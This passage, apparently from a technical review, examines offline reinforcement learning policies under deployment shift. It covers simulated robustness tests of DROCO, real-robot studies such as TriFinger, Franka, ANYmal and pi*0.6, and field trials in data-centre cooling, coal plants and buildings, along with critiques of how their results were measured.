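| Walker2d, unaltered | 106.0 | 98.9 | 93.7 |
| Walker2d, minimum-Q at 0.2 | 81.2 | 43.6 | 23.1 |

OTDF was the best of the three on the unaltered HalfCheetah but fell behind DROCO after every change. So although OTDF learned well from mismatched data, this did not make its policy robust to new physics.

Qiao and colleagues also corrupted 30% of the source data and ran the resulting policies in the unaltered environment. DROCO's average over eight pairs of datasets fell from 74.4 to 70.9 with random rewards and to 41.7 with altered observations. These results show how well DROCO tolerates flawed training data, not how a finished policy handles a faulty sensor.

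The minimum-Q test suits DROCO particularly well because it closely resembles the worst case in DROCO's theory. It also relies on estimated values, and inaccurate estimates made CQL look more robust than it was in earlier attacks on observations.

The comparison lacks a useful baseline, IQL trained on the pooled data. DROCO trains its policy with IQL and keeps all the source data, whereas IGDF and OTDF discard some of it, so part of DROCO's advantage may come from keeping more data. The comparison also lacks a method designed for test-time robustness, such as RORL or RFQI.

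### Did the source data preview the test?

The tests restrict joints and alter limbs to match the kinds of change used to create the source domains. In the HalfCheetah tests, the source robot had a restricted joint but normal limbs. DROCO lost 19.3% of its score with restricted joints and 42.1% with altered limbs. Qiao and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the lack of altered limbs in the source data.

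This is plausible, but an easy change to the limbs may be harder to handle than an easy restriction of the joints. The source data also can't fully explain DROCO's lead, because DROCO did better than both rivals when the source robots had altered limbs and the test restricted their joints.

If previews help, users might choose a simulator with faults like those they expect. That would be harder with unexpected faults, and the tests provide less evidence about them.

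### How much the worst-case penalty contributes

DROCO used $\beta = 0.1$ for half of its 32 pairs of datasets, including both pairs in the table of altered robots. On those two pairs, it therefore applied only a tenth of the worst-case correction, yet its performance still fell less than that of the competing methods.

Qiao and colleagues also compared the tuned penalties with a fixed $\beta$ of 1. The larger penalty made policies slightly more robust to altered robots but usually lowered their nominal scores. The robustness test covered three pairs of datasets, but the tuned $\beta$ was already 1 for one of them, so only the other two show the effect of a stronger penalty.

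This experiment varies pessimism and then changes the robot's body, which is close to the test missing from the actuator studies. More pessimism helped a little, but the penalty here concerns the target robot's likely response, so it may not have the same effect as a penalty on unfamiliar actions.

Replacing the Huber loss with a squared loss made the policies less robust to all three kinds of change, so some of DROCO's robustness seems to come from limiting the influence of bad source data, which the two guarantees do not cover.

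### The cost in nominal return

DROCO did not give up nominal performance on average. These are the average normalised scores over sixteen pairs of datasets for each type of source robot, with all policies tested on the unaltered target robot:

| Source robot | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF | IQL on pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted joints | 69.1 | 60.6 | 60.3 | 57.8 |
| Altered limbs | 72.9 | 64.1 | 63.3 | 61.4 |

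DROCO scored lower than OTDF on some expert datasets. On Hopper with altered limbs in the source domain, it scored 92.5 and OTDF scored 113.2. Qiao and colleagues attribute such results to a trade-off between performance and robustness. But DROCO used a $\beta$ of only 0.1 in the Hopper case, so strong pessimism probably doesn't explain the gap.

Using separate settings for each pair of datasets also improved the averages. The paper suggests starting with $\beta$ no higher than 1 and a Huber threshold of 30 or 50, but the best values varied between tasks.

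### How closely the changes resemble wear

Qiao and colleagues motivate DROCO with the gradual wear of a robot's parts, but their source robots have much more drastic faults. In one version of HalfCheetah, a thigh joint keeps only 1% of its normal range, and in another, both thighs have almost no length. The changes at test time use ODRL's levels, which can be milder. For Ant, for example, Lyu and colleagues reduce the hips' range from 30 degrees on either side to 24, 15 or 6.

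A restricted joint moves normally until it reaches its new limit, then stops abruptly, as if blocked by dirt or a bent part. Ordinary wear is more likely to weaken the motor or add friction or looseness throughout the movement. Altering the limbs is even less like wear, and more like fitting the robot with a different part.

The robustness tests were all run in simulation, and none of them changed friction or motor strength or combined several kinds of change. Qiao and colleagues also found that DROCO and the methods they compared it with all performed poorly when a maze's layout or a robot hand changed between the source and target domains, even without further changes at deployment.

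## Offline policies on real robots

In simulation, researchers such as Qiao and colleagues can change a joint by an exact amount and restart the robot as often as they like. Tests on hardware are slower and more expensive, and many don't deliberately change the conditions between training and deployment.

How well an offline policy performs on a real robot depends on how its training data relates to that robot. The policy may learn from logs of the robot it will control. It may learn in a simulator, or from simulated data combined with a robot's log, and then move to hardware. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes training in simulation as a common approach in robotics, often helped by randomised physics. The policy may also run on a robot that has changed since the logs were recorded, because a joint has worn or the robot now carries a load.

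Running a policy on the robot that supplied its data follows D4RL's procedure on real hardware. This tests learning from noisy, imperfect data. To test deployment shift deliberately, researchers must either move a policy from a simulator to a robot or change the robot after collecting the data. An unmodified robot still varies a little as its battery drains, its motors warm up and dust collects, but a test cannot show how much of this variation a policy tolerates unless someone measures it.

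### The TriFinger robots

Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, used a group of identical TriFinger robots. Each has three arms, with three joints per arm, arranged around a bowl-shaped arena containing a cube. The two tasks are pushing the cube to a target on the floor and lifting it to hold it at a target position and orientation. A trial succeeds if, when time runs out, the cube is within 2 centimetres of the target and, for lifting, within 22 degrees of the target orientation.

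The researchers trained expert policies online in a simulator with randomised friction and other physics, then ran them on six real robots to collect data. The expert dataset for pushing contains 16 hours of data, or 2.8 million steps, and the one for lifting contains 20 hours, or 3.6 million steps. The researchers also recorded matching datasets in a second simulator. They then ran each offline policy on the system, real or simulated, that its data came from.

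The comparison included behaviour cloning, CQL and IQL, along with AWAC and CRR, two methods that clone logged actions but give more weight to those with higher estimated values. These are the success rates with expert data:

| Task and system | Expert | Cloning | CRR | AWAC | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, simulated | 95% | 83% | 94% | 92% | 88% | 3% |
| Pushing, real | 92% | 74% | 87% | 80% | 75% | 54% |
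| Lifting, simulated | 87% | 80% | 84% | 84% | 80% | 1% |
| Lifting, real | 66% | 28% | 54% | 31% | 48% | 0% |

The expert learned in simulation, so the drop in its lifting success rate from 87% to 66% reflects the move to real robots. The offline policies in the table's bottom row learned from real-robot data and didn't face that move, yet they fell further behind their expert than the policies trained in simulation did. AWAC reached 97% of the expert's success rate in simulation but only 47% on hardware. For IQL, the figures were 92% and 73%.

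We can learn little about real robots from CQL's failure at lifting, because it also failed in simulation. On the pushing task, CQL did much better on real robots than in simulation. Gürtler and colleagues suggest that the real robots' less predictable responses gave it broader training data.

The lifting results use settings tuned in the simulator, and this tuning helped less on hardware. It raised IQL's success rate from 47% to 80% in simulation, but only from 29% to 48% on the real robot. CRR's success rate on the real robot fell from 57% to 54% after tuning.

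More varied data did not always help either. Adding an equal amount of data from a weaker, noisier policy to half of the expert data lowered CRR's success rate at real lifting from 37% to 29% and IQL's from 30% to 15%. At real pushing, the same kind of addition raised CRR's success rate from 78% to 84%. Broad data made simulated robots more tolerant of faulty motors, but it can also lower nominal performance.

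### Noise, delay and differences between robots

A TriFinger's cameras update the cube's position only ten times a second, and each update arrives 100 to 200 milliseconds late. The simulator already included delays in sensing and action, so delay alone probably doesn't explain why offline policies did worse on hardware.

To test the effect of noise, Gürtler and colleagues recorded new simulated lifting data with up to twice the noise they had measured on the real robots. Success rates fell slowly as noise increased, though cloning and IQL improved at first, probably because the noise spread the data over more states. Each policy was trained and tested at the same noise level, so the experiment shows that noisy data is usable, but not that a policy can cope with a sensor that becomes noisier after training.

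They suspect that the remaining gap comes from soft fingertips, bending limbs and complicated contact with the cube, which the simulator models poorly. They inferred this by elimination, without varying any of these factors on the robots.

The expert's success rate also varied significantly between the six robots, but was at least 80% for pushing and 60% for lifting on every robot. The researchers then ran the offline policies on another TriFinger that had supplied no data. With default settings, CRR succeeded in 91% of pushing trials and 64% of lifting trials there, compared with 87% and 57% in the main tests. The other algorithms also performed about as well as before.

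This was a small but real deployment shift, and the policies handled it. Their training data came from six robots with slightly different motors and joints, which probably helped. Testing on one extra robot of the same design cannot show how the policies would perform after months of wear, or if all the data had come from a single machine.

The team also tried to keep wear and dirt from affecting the data. They cleaned the robots before recording each dataset, and automatic checks shut down any machine with a fault. Between episodes, the fingers pushed the cube away from the arena's wall, because the expert had trouble retrieving it from there. In the expert lifting data, only 3% of these resets left the cube's centre within 6 centimetres of the wall. The resets let the robots run without human help, but they also removed nearly all instances of a known cause of failure from the data.

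### A robot arm with gaps in its data

In *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022) objected to using data from half-trained policies, because few laboratories would run such policies on an expensive arm. They wrote a careful controller by hand and used it to record almost 3,000 mostly successful episodes with a Franka arm, a common research robot. In the simplest task the arm moved to a given position. In the others it slid, lifted, or picked up and placed a heavy glass lid.

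The study compared behavior cloning with AWAC, IQL and MOReL, which trains a policy inside a learned model of the dynamics. An episode's score is the highest reward reached at any point during it. The study tested each method with four ways of representing states and actions, and the table gives the highest of the method's four average scores.

| Task | Cloning | MOReL | AWAC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
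| Reach | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Slide | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Lift | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Pick and place | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

IQL beat behavior cloning at sliding and lifting, and cloning beat every offline method at picking and placing. Statistical tests supported all three differences, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.041. However, each method used the representation that did best in trials on the robot, much as D4RL users tune their algorithms in the simulator.

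The choice of state and action representation greatly affected scores. Cloning scored best on pick-and-place when the policy received joint speeds and commanded joint positions directly. With the same setup, MOReL, AWAC and IQL all scored below zero. Zhou and colleagues used negative scores to record violent crashes. These three methods did better when they commanded changes in position, which keeps each movement closer to the arm's current posture. Conservative training on safe demonstrations was therefore not enough to make a policy safe.

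Zhou and colleagues ran two tests in situations missing from the training data. For sliding, they removed every episode in which the lid started in the middle of the table, retrained the policies, and tested them from that position. Cloning's score fell from 0.79 with all the data to 0.76 without those episodes. AWAC's rose from 0.81 to 0.83 and MOReL's from 0.78 to 0.79, while IQL's stayed at 0.81. The offline methods performed well despite the gap, but it was an easy one because the data still covered both sides of it.

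In the other test, the arm had to slide the lid after a goal that moved along the outline of a shape, although every goal in the training data had stood still. Cloning got stuck and failed to complete the circle, the square and the figure 8. The offline methods largely followed the curves, which is good evidence that they could use a familiar movement in a new way. The arm, lid and table were unchanged, so the test provides no evidence about a heavier lid or a weaker motor.

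Training on data from other tasks sometimes worked better than training on data from the target task. IQL scored 0.60 at picking and placing when trained on pick-and-place data, and 0.84 when trained only on sliding and lifting data. The policy trained on sliding and lifting had learned to grasp the lid more reliably. Adding the pick-and-place data to the sliding and lifting data lowered IQL's lifting score from 0.86 to 0.68.

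### RWM-U and the right amount of pessimism

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) adapted MOPO's approach for two walking robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. Its world model, RWM-U, is trained on logs to predict the robot's next sensor readings from the previous 32 steps. The model has an ensemble of five output networks.

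Training then takes place in imagination:

1. Start from a state in the logs and let the policy choose an action.
2. Average the five predictions and use the result as the next observation.
3. Repeat for up to 100 steps, feeding each prediction back into the model.
4. Lower the reward at every step where the five predictions disagree.
5. Improve the policy with PPO, using the lowered rewards.

The reward in step 4 is

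$$\tilde{r} = r - \lambda u$$

where $u$ is the variance of the five predictions and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the networks predict forward speeds of 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 metres per second. Their variance is 0.0002. If the action is less familiar and they predict 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the variance is 0.02, so a spread ten times as wide produces a penalty a hundred times as large.

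On ANYmal D, disagreement within the ensemble rose with the model's actual error as predictions extended further into the future. Penalizing disagreement should therefore steer the policy away from many of the model's mistakes. Like other ensembles, this one would not detect wear that develops later.

Li and colleagues varied the penalty weight $\lambda$ and ran the resulting policies on both robots. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the policies earned high rewards in imagined rollouts but produced unstable gaits and frequent collisions on hardware. With $\lambda = 2$, the robots stood still or made small, useless movements. With $\lambda = 1$, they walked stably. A version with no penalty collided and fell in the simulated walking tasks.

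Few other studies show how the amount of pessimism affects a policy on hardware, and here both too little and too much made the policy useless. Imagined reward was a poor guide to choosing the penalty, because policies trained with too small a penalty earned very high imagined reward. A user without a realistic simulator might have to risk damaging the robot to find the right penalty.

The researchers also varied the mixture of simulated and real data for ANYmal D, keeping the total at one million steps. These are normalised scores on the real robot:

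| Simulated steps | Real steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The policy that collected the real data scored 0.79, and one trained online in a carefully tuned simulator scored 0.88. A policy trained offline on simulated logs alone beat the collecting policy on hardware, and adding some real data raised the score further.

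Li and colleagues attribute the later decline to the narrow range of the real logs, which contain few falls or other risky events. A robot that walks carefully inside a safety boundary produces little data on how to recover from a stumble. But each increase in real data also removed simulated data, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The real logs also did not record which feet were touching the ground, which the simulator does record and the reward calculation needs. The appendix gives a total of about 200,000 steps of real data, which does not match the two larger amounts in the table.

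Zhou and colleagues had run MOReL on the Franka arm in 2022, so Li and colleagues' claim to the first successful deployment of offline model-based learning on a physical robot is too broad. The narrower claim, about long imagined runs with an uncertainty penalty on walking robots, fits the evidence better. Li and colleagues also argue that methods built on Q-functions, such as CQL, do not transfer reliably to real walking robots. DARA's BCQ and CQL policies did walk on one, but only over short distances.

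### Large policies that learn from their own logs

Vision-language-action models, such as the π0.5 model that Chen and colleagues tested, usually learn by imitation. $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to π0.5 that the company Physical Intelligence trained with offline reinforcement learning. The company first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot.

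The RECAP method first trains a value function to predict how many steps remain until a task succeeds. It then compares the predictions before and after a short sequence of actions to calculate the sequence's advantage, which is how many more steps it saved than expected. Suppose the value function predicts that a robot folding a shirt has 100 steps to go. Ten steps later, the prediction should be 90. If it is 80, the advantage is +10, and if it is 95, the advantage is −5.

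The policy trains on all of these actions, good and bad, with a text label that marks whether each action's advantage was above a threshold. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the positive label, which prompts it to act as in the better examples. Like IQL, RECAP never estimates the value of an action that is missing from the logs, and it keeps the policy fairly close to the logged behaviour.

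After the initial training, the robot practises a particular task. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert sometimes takes over by remote control to correct a mistake. The new recordings join the dataset, and both networks train again. This training treats the expert's corrections as good actions, whatever their estimated advantage. Each round uses fixed data, but the robot runs new trials between rounds, so the overall process isn't strictly offline learning.

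The tasks were folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. Practice more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and for the harder laundry task, and cut their failure rates by at least half. The policy had trained on eleven types of laundry, but the measurements for the harder task used only button-up shirts.

Amin and colleagues also ran the espresso policy for 13 hours and had a robot fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The laundry test changed both the scene and the objects, but measuring how much reinforcement learning contributed there would require having an earlier version of the policy fold the same laundry in the same place. Clothes and cardboard vary between attempts, so these policies must handle some physical variety, but that is different from a change in the robot itself, such as weakened motors.

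*OVOGO* (2026), a newer method, aims to get more improvement from each recording. It trains a value function on logged robot experience, then has the current policy generate new actions for the logged situations and learns from their estimated values. This saves robot time but brings back the problem of judging actions the robot never tried. OVOGO improved its starting model on three benchmarks and one real task with a dexterous hand, and did better than the other offline methods tested.

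### Heavier loads and weaker joints

None of these hardware studies deliberately weakened a motor. *RoboAda* (2026) provides the clearest recent examples of this kind of change with a large robot policy, but in simulation, with tests that build on the LIBERO family of tasks. The changes include a slower response to commands, a six-step delay, weakened joints and objects that look normal but are 100 times heavier. The policy cannot see any of these changes before the robot moves.

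In one episode, the arm carried an extra load of 35 newtons, the weight of about 3.6 kilograms. In another, one joint had 80% of its normal torque. A large model called Cosmos Policy, with its weights frozen, planned the right route both times but ran out of time, after 280 steps with the load and 520 with the weak joint. When RoboAda adjusted to the altered physics during the episode, the robot finished in 167 steps with the load and 217 with the weak joint.

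These two examples were chosen as illustrations and are not average results. They support the argument for adaptive policies, because the robot's slow movement was itself a sign of the fault. They also show why the type of failure matters. An arm that runs out of time may need only a stronger push, whereas one that reaches for the wrong object has a different problem, but both count as zero in a success rate.

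### Small samples and different meanings of success

Trials on hardware take so long that researchers often run only a few. If a policy succeeds in 9 of 12 trials, its observed success rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%. Zhou and colleagues used 12 trials for most policies. They used continuous scores, which contain more information than a count of successes, and repeated the most important comparisons with three training seeds, for 36 trials each. Even with so few trials per policy, the study took more than 800 hours of robot time and 270 hours of human work.

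The definition of success can also change the apparent result. In the expert lifting data from the TriFinger robots, the cube reached its target at some point in 87% of episodes but was still there at the end in about two-thirds. Much of the difference came from the cube slipping or being dropped. Zhou and colleagues' score uses the best moment of each episode, so an arm that lifts the lid perfectly and then drops it still gets a high score.

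A policy can earn a higher average reward than another but succeed less often. With mixed-quality data and default settings, IQL earned a return of 827 when lifting a cube with a real robot, while CRR earned only 633. But CRR succeeded in 17% of trials and IQL in 11%, because IQL often brought the cube close to the target without meeting the required precision. Amin and colleagues report successes per hour alongside success rates, and this measure favours faster robots. A robot that attempts 20 shirts an hour and folds 60% correctly completes 12, while one that attempts 10 and folds 90% correctly completes 9. The faster robot completes more shirts but also leaves eight badly folded, compared with one for the slower robot.

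Researchers would need fewer hardware trials if logged data could predict the results. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports mixed evidence. Across six versions of a Google robot's policy, real success had a correlation of only 0.31 with how closely the policy's actions matched logged ones, but 0.92 with success in a simulator designed to look like the real scene. In a separate comparison of 15 models, rankings by a measure called SoftOPC had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the real results, compared with only 0.48 for the Bellman error. Some measures can therefore do far better than the method that performed worse than chance in NeoRL.

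## Field trials in data-centre cooling and power plants

Power plants and data centres suit offline learning because, as in hospitals, experiments are risky but years of records already exist. A power plant also has to keep generating electricity, so its operators can't reset it after every trial as a laboratory can with a robot. Nobody has an exact simulator of its boiler either. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), which draws on a deployment at a research factory, names offline learning as a next step because it would reduce the need for detailed simulation.

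Industrial logs are long but often cover only a narrow range of settings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in the cooling plants of large buildings. Fixed rules had controlled the equipment and repeated many of the same settings throughout the log. A network trained on this data could predict energy use well without using the settings at all, which made it useless for choosing them. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predictions changed as engineers expected.

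### What changes after training

Luo and colleagues give examples of all three main kinds of deployment shift:

- **Dynamics shift:** scale, dirt and corrosion build up in a chiller over months or years and make it less efficient. Its efficiency jumps when somebody cleans it.
- **Observation perturbation:** temperature sensors drift away from their original calibration, and the readings jump when technicians recalibrate them.
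- **Action perturbation:** engineers changed the software that turns the policy's settings into equipment commands several times during the trial.

Weather and demand also change, but a long log includes many hot days and busy hours, while it may have no example of a newly cleaned chiller or a newly worn fan.

### Cooling two server rooms

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. Each room has 10 or 11 cooling units, which blow air across pipes of cold water. The policy sets every unit's fan speed and water valve. The training logs contained about 180,000 records over 20 months for Room A and about 140,000 over 15 months for Room B, far fewer than the million steps in a typical D4RL dataset.

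To learn from so little data, the researchers built some physics into the model. They used a graph neural network, which passes information along links, and linked each sensor to its neighbours and to the cooling units that affect it. The model therefore does not have to learn the room's layout from the logs.

They also used time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of physics keep the same form when time runs backwards. One network, $f$, predicts how the state changes over a time step, and another, $g$, predicts the reverse change. Training penalises

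$$\ell_{\text{sym}} = \lVert f(z_s,z_a) + g(z_s + f(z_s,z_a),\,z_a)\rVert^2$$

where $z_s$ and $z_a$ are compressed versions of the state and action. If $f$ predicts a change of +0.3 and $g$ predicts −0.3 on the way back, the penalty is zero. If $g$ predicts −0.1, the penalty is 0.2² = 0.04. Heat doesn't flow from cold air into hot servers by itself, so this is best understood as a check that the two predictions agree. Both the graph and the symmetry term reduced the model's prediction errors.

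The policy's training maximises

$$\lambda Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2 - \ell_{\text{sym}}(s,\pi(s))$$

The first two terms come from TD3+BC, but the Q-function here uses the compressed state and action. The third makes the policy avoid actions for which the forward and reverse predictions disagree. Putting a moderately larger weight on the Q-value makes the policy less conservative. Zhan and colleagues found that this could save more energy, but they give no scores for the different weights.

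### How much energy the policy saved

The trials ran between January and December 2024 and totalled more than 2,000 hours. The baseline was the data centre's existing PID system, whose controllers respond to the current temperature error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The table shows the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

| Controller | Dates in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
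|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5–6 May | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| Policy on 4 units, PID on the rest | 7–9 May | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| Policy on 6 units, PID on the rest | 23–29 September | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Policy on all units | 30 October–12 November | 3.4% | 4.9% |

These ratios correspond to savings of 14% to 21%. The policy ran the fans more slowly and opened the water valves slightly wider. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so a fan running 10% slower uses about 27% less power.

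The largest savings are the least certain because they come from short tests. The reported runs in which the policy controlled every unit lasted 24 hours in Room A and 55 hours in Room B, and the researchers compared them with a few hours of PID control in May. Better evidence comes from Room B in the summer, when the policy controlled four units for two weeks and PID then controlled the same units for two weeks. The policy used less energy at every level of server load, so the saving seems real, although its exact size is uncertain.

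The saving also covers only the cooling units, not the pumps and chillers that supply their cold water. Because the units use far less electricity than the servers, the full-control saving equals only about 1% of the servers' consumption. Opening the valves wider could also make the chillers use more energy. Zhan and colleagues found that the water temperature and pump frequency stayed stable when the policy took over, which makes a large increase less likely, but they did not report the chillers' energy use.

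*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) shows how much such boundaries can matter. In its simulation, a new controller runs one zone of a building and appears to cut that zone's heating bill by $1.83, or 18%. But the cooler zone draws heat from the rest of the building, which costs $1.21 to replace, so the true saving is $0.62. Of 80 field papers on commercial buildings, 46 tested control of only part of a building, and none of the 46 explicitly corrected for this effect. The server-room figures appear to avoid the problem within each room, because they include all the cooling units even when the policy controlled only four.

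### Safeguards in the server rooms

The policy sent its commands straight to the cooling units, and the paper describes no automatic system that could override it. The main safeguards were precautions taken beforehand. The researchers inspected the commands of candidate policies before letting them control anything, and the data centre's operator initially gave the researchers only four units per room. The researchers also averaged each command with the previous four, so a single bad output would have only a fifth of its normal effect at first.

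The reward penalised cold-aisle temperatures above 25°C, and no violation occurred during the trials. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty may not be enough to ensure safety in some special conditions. In the early trials, the PID units could have compensated for the policy's mistakes. Only the later full-control runs removed that backup.

The team compared algorithms in a separate test room with 22 servers and a stricter temperature limit of 22°C. CQL saved energy but performed poorly on temperature safety, while the new method stayed within the limit. CQL lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions, but this did not guard against overheating.

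One episode in Room B came closer to testing robustness. The load on a rack of servers dropped sharply and then rose again. A unit controlled by the policy adjusted its fan and valve, while another controlled by PID kept its fan speed constant and barely moved its valve. This shows the policy adapting to a visible change, but its logs may have contained similar swings.

### DeepThermal in coal-fired power plants

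*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) had earlier applied offline learning to coal-fired power plants. A plant grinds coal to powder, burns it with carefully placed jets of air, and uses the heat to make steam. The policy recommends settings for the valves and other controls. Its reward gives 80% of the weight to combustion efficiency and 20% to lower nitrogen oxide emissions. The method separately estimates violations of safety limits, such as those on pressure and temperature.

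The training data came from one to two years of operation, with a record every 20 to 30 seconds, which usually gave one to two million records per plant. The researchers left out very old records because the equipment had since changed or deteriorated. They combined readings from more than 800 sensors into 100 to 170 state variables, and about 100 controls into 30 to 50 actions.

The learned simulator is a recurrent network with a block for each stage, from grinding to burning to steam. Each block passes information to the next, as the physical process does. The simulator still makes mistakes, so the training method, called MORE, applies two checks to each simulated step:

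1. Add small random changes to the simulator's input several times. If the predictions vary too much, discard the step.
2. Estimate how common the state and action are in the real log. If they are rare, keep the step but reduce its reward.

The reduced reward is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r}{1+\kappa(l-p)}$$

where $p$ is the estimated density of similar data, $l$ is the threshold and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\kappa = 5$ and a density 0.2 below the threshold, a reward of 1 becomes 0.5. MOPO's penalty depends on the model's uncertainty instead.

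On D4RL's HalfCheetah, a lenient first check worked better with varied data and a strict one with narrower data. Like the ensembles used on robots, these checks can't detect wear that begins after training, so the designers planned to retrain the policy with new data every few months.

### What the power-plant tests measured

DeepThermal went into use at four Chinese plants: Nanning, Langfang, Shanxi Xingneng and Xinzhou Guangyu. Zhan and colleagues report successful tests at all four and give detailed results for two. Most tests lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the longest lasted about two hours. The largest gain in combustion efficiency in each test ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 percentage points at Nanning and from 0.51 to 0.65 at Langfang. In one Langfang test, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99%.

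The researchers estimate that a gain of 0.5% in a 600-megawatt unit would save more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year. That saving depends on the gain lasting, which an hour-long test can't show.

The comparison also favours the policy because it measures the highest efficiency during the test against the starting value. If efficiency normally varies by 0.2 points, its highest value in an hour will usually exceed its first even if the policy does nothing. However, other readings support a real improvement. In the same Langfang test, the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7°C to 128.1°C, so less heat escaped up the chimney.

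Human operators carried out the policy's recommendations and could decline any that looked dangerous. This is sensible in a power plant, but it means the tests measured the combined performance of the policy and an experienced operator. Without a record of rejected recommendations, nobody can tell how the policy would have performed alone.

### Trials in occupied buildings

Luo and colleagues made a stronger comparison in trials at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. For three months, they alternated daily between their policy and the existing rule-based controller. They discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The policy saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other.

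An ensemble of networks predicted the energy use and temperatures that would follow each possible action. The policy was pessimistic when the networks disagreed, assuming higher energy use and a greater risk of breaking a limit. The building's own control system could also override an unsafe command by modifying it, a safeguard that the server-room paper does not describe.

Luo and colleagues retrained the policy every day and let it explore, so the trial was not purely offline learning. Savings grew during the trial, but they could not tell whether the cause was more data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather. They did not test versions with parts removed, because each version would have needed a long run under similar conditions.

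In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) describe the methods and failures of a newer trial in unusual detail. They heated an occupied house in Indiana for a month with a policy that first learned to imitate logged behaviour and then updated itself daily. They also published their rules for excluding days and a confidence interval for each saving.

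The policy used 20.9% less energy than the ordinary thermostat after correction for the weather (95% interval 2.6% to 38.4%). It also kept the house colder, averaging 18.3°C instead of 19.9°C. Correcting for indoor temperature as well reduced the saving to 8.0%. The occupants reported discomfort three times, first on the second day.

The daily updates did not always improve the model. One learned value drifted until, in the model, sunshine cooled the house. The policy planned heating power but could only send the thermostat a target temperature, so the heat pump's power use sometimes differed greatly from the plan. The team abandoned its first choice of algorithm before the trial because it was unworkable in practice.

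### Learning before or after deployment

Updating a policy on the real system can be expensive at first. *Comparison of online and offline deep reinforcement learning with model predictive control* (Brandi, Fiorentini and Capozzoli, 2022) measured this cost in a simulated office building with a chiller and a cold-water tank. An agent that learned entirely online had 160% higher costs during its first four weeks, but by the last month its costs were only 3.6% above those of the model-based strategies. The "offline" agent trained beforehand on a model of the building, so the comparison provides little evidence about learning from a fixed log alone.

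In *Online Implementation of a Soft Actor-Critic Agent to Enhance Indoor Temperature Control*, Coraci, Brandi and colleagues (2023) simulated known changes, including altered occupancy and a building with different thermal properties. An agent that kept learning had 48% less total temperature violation than one that stayed fixed, though it used slightly more energy. This is direct evidence that updating an agent can help after a change, but it doesn't come from a real building.

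*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes policies for two other industrial systems, a distillation column and tanks that grow algae. Both policies learned from logged data before deployment and then continued to train on the real process.

### Why success in the field is weak evidence of robustness

These trials exposed policies to real weather, changing loads and imperfect sensors, which simulated benchmarks often leave out. The 2,000 hours in the server rooms make it unlikely that ordinary variation would quickly cause the policy to fail. But as in the tests on unmodified robots, nobody measured how far conditions moved from those in the logs. The changes during a trial may have been mild, and how much wear or sensor error the policy could tolerate is unknown.

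Retraining makes the results harder to interpret. If a policy still saves energy after a year of monthly updates, the updating process has worked, but no single policy has been tested for the whole year. Overrides, operators and other controllers can also obscure a policy's mistake by limiting its effect to a slightly smaller saving.

Published trials probably give too favourable a picture as well, since companies have little reason to publicise a policy they soon switched off. Developers usually run the tests themselves. Zhan and colleagues, for example, are using the web page that presents their server-room results to recruit for an industrial AI start-up. Outsiders cannot easily check results when the plant and its data are private. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted an earlier claim of a 40% cut in Google's cooling energy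 for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

### Records that would reveal retention

Routine maintenance offers a way to measure robustness without damaging anything. Cleaning a chiller or recalibrating a sensor changes the system on a known date, and engineers can measure the size of the change. To calculate how much performance a policy kept, a reader would need:

- the version of the policy, with no retraining during the comparison
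- the date of the change and measurements of the equipment before and after it
- the policy's commands, the commands that the equipment executed, and every intervention by a person or safety system
- energy use across the whole cooling system or plant, along with temperature violations and any excluded hours
- the same records for the old controller, alternating with the policy both before and after the change

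Lower energy use is better, so dividing a policy's energy total after a change by its total before doesn't give retention in the usual sense. The saving compared with the old controller is a better measure. Suppose the old controller uses 100 kilowatt-hours a day before a sensor is recalibrated and the policy uses 85, a saving of 15%. Afterwards, in similar weather, they use 110 and 99, a saving of 10%, so the policy has kept two-thirds of its advantage. Without the old controller's figures, readers might blame the policy alone for the rise from 85 to 99, although the old controller also needed more energy after the recalibration.
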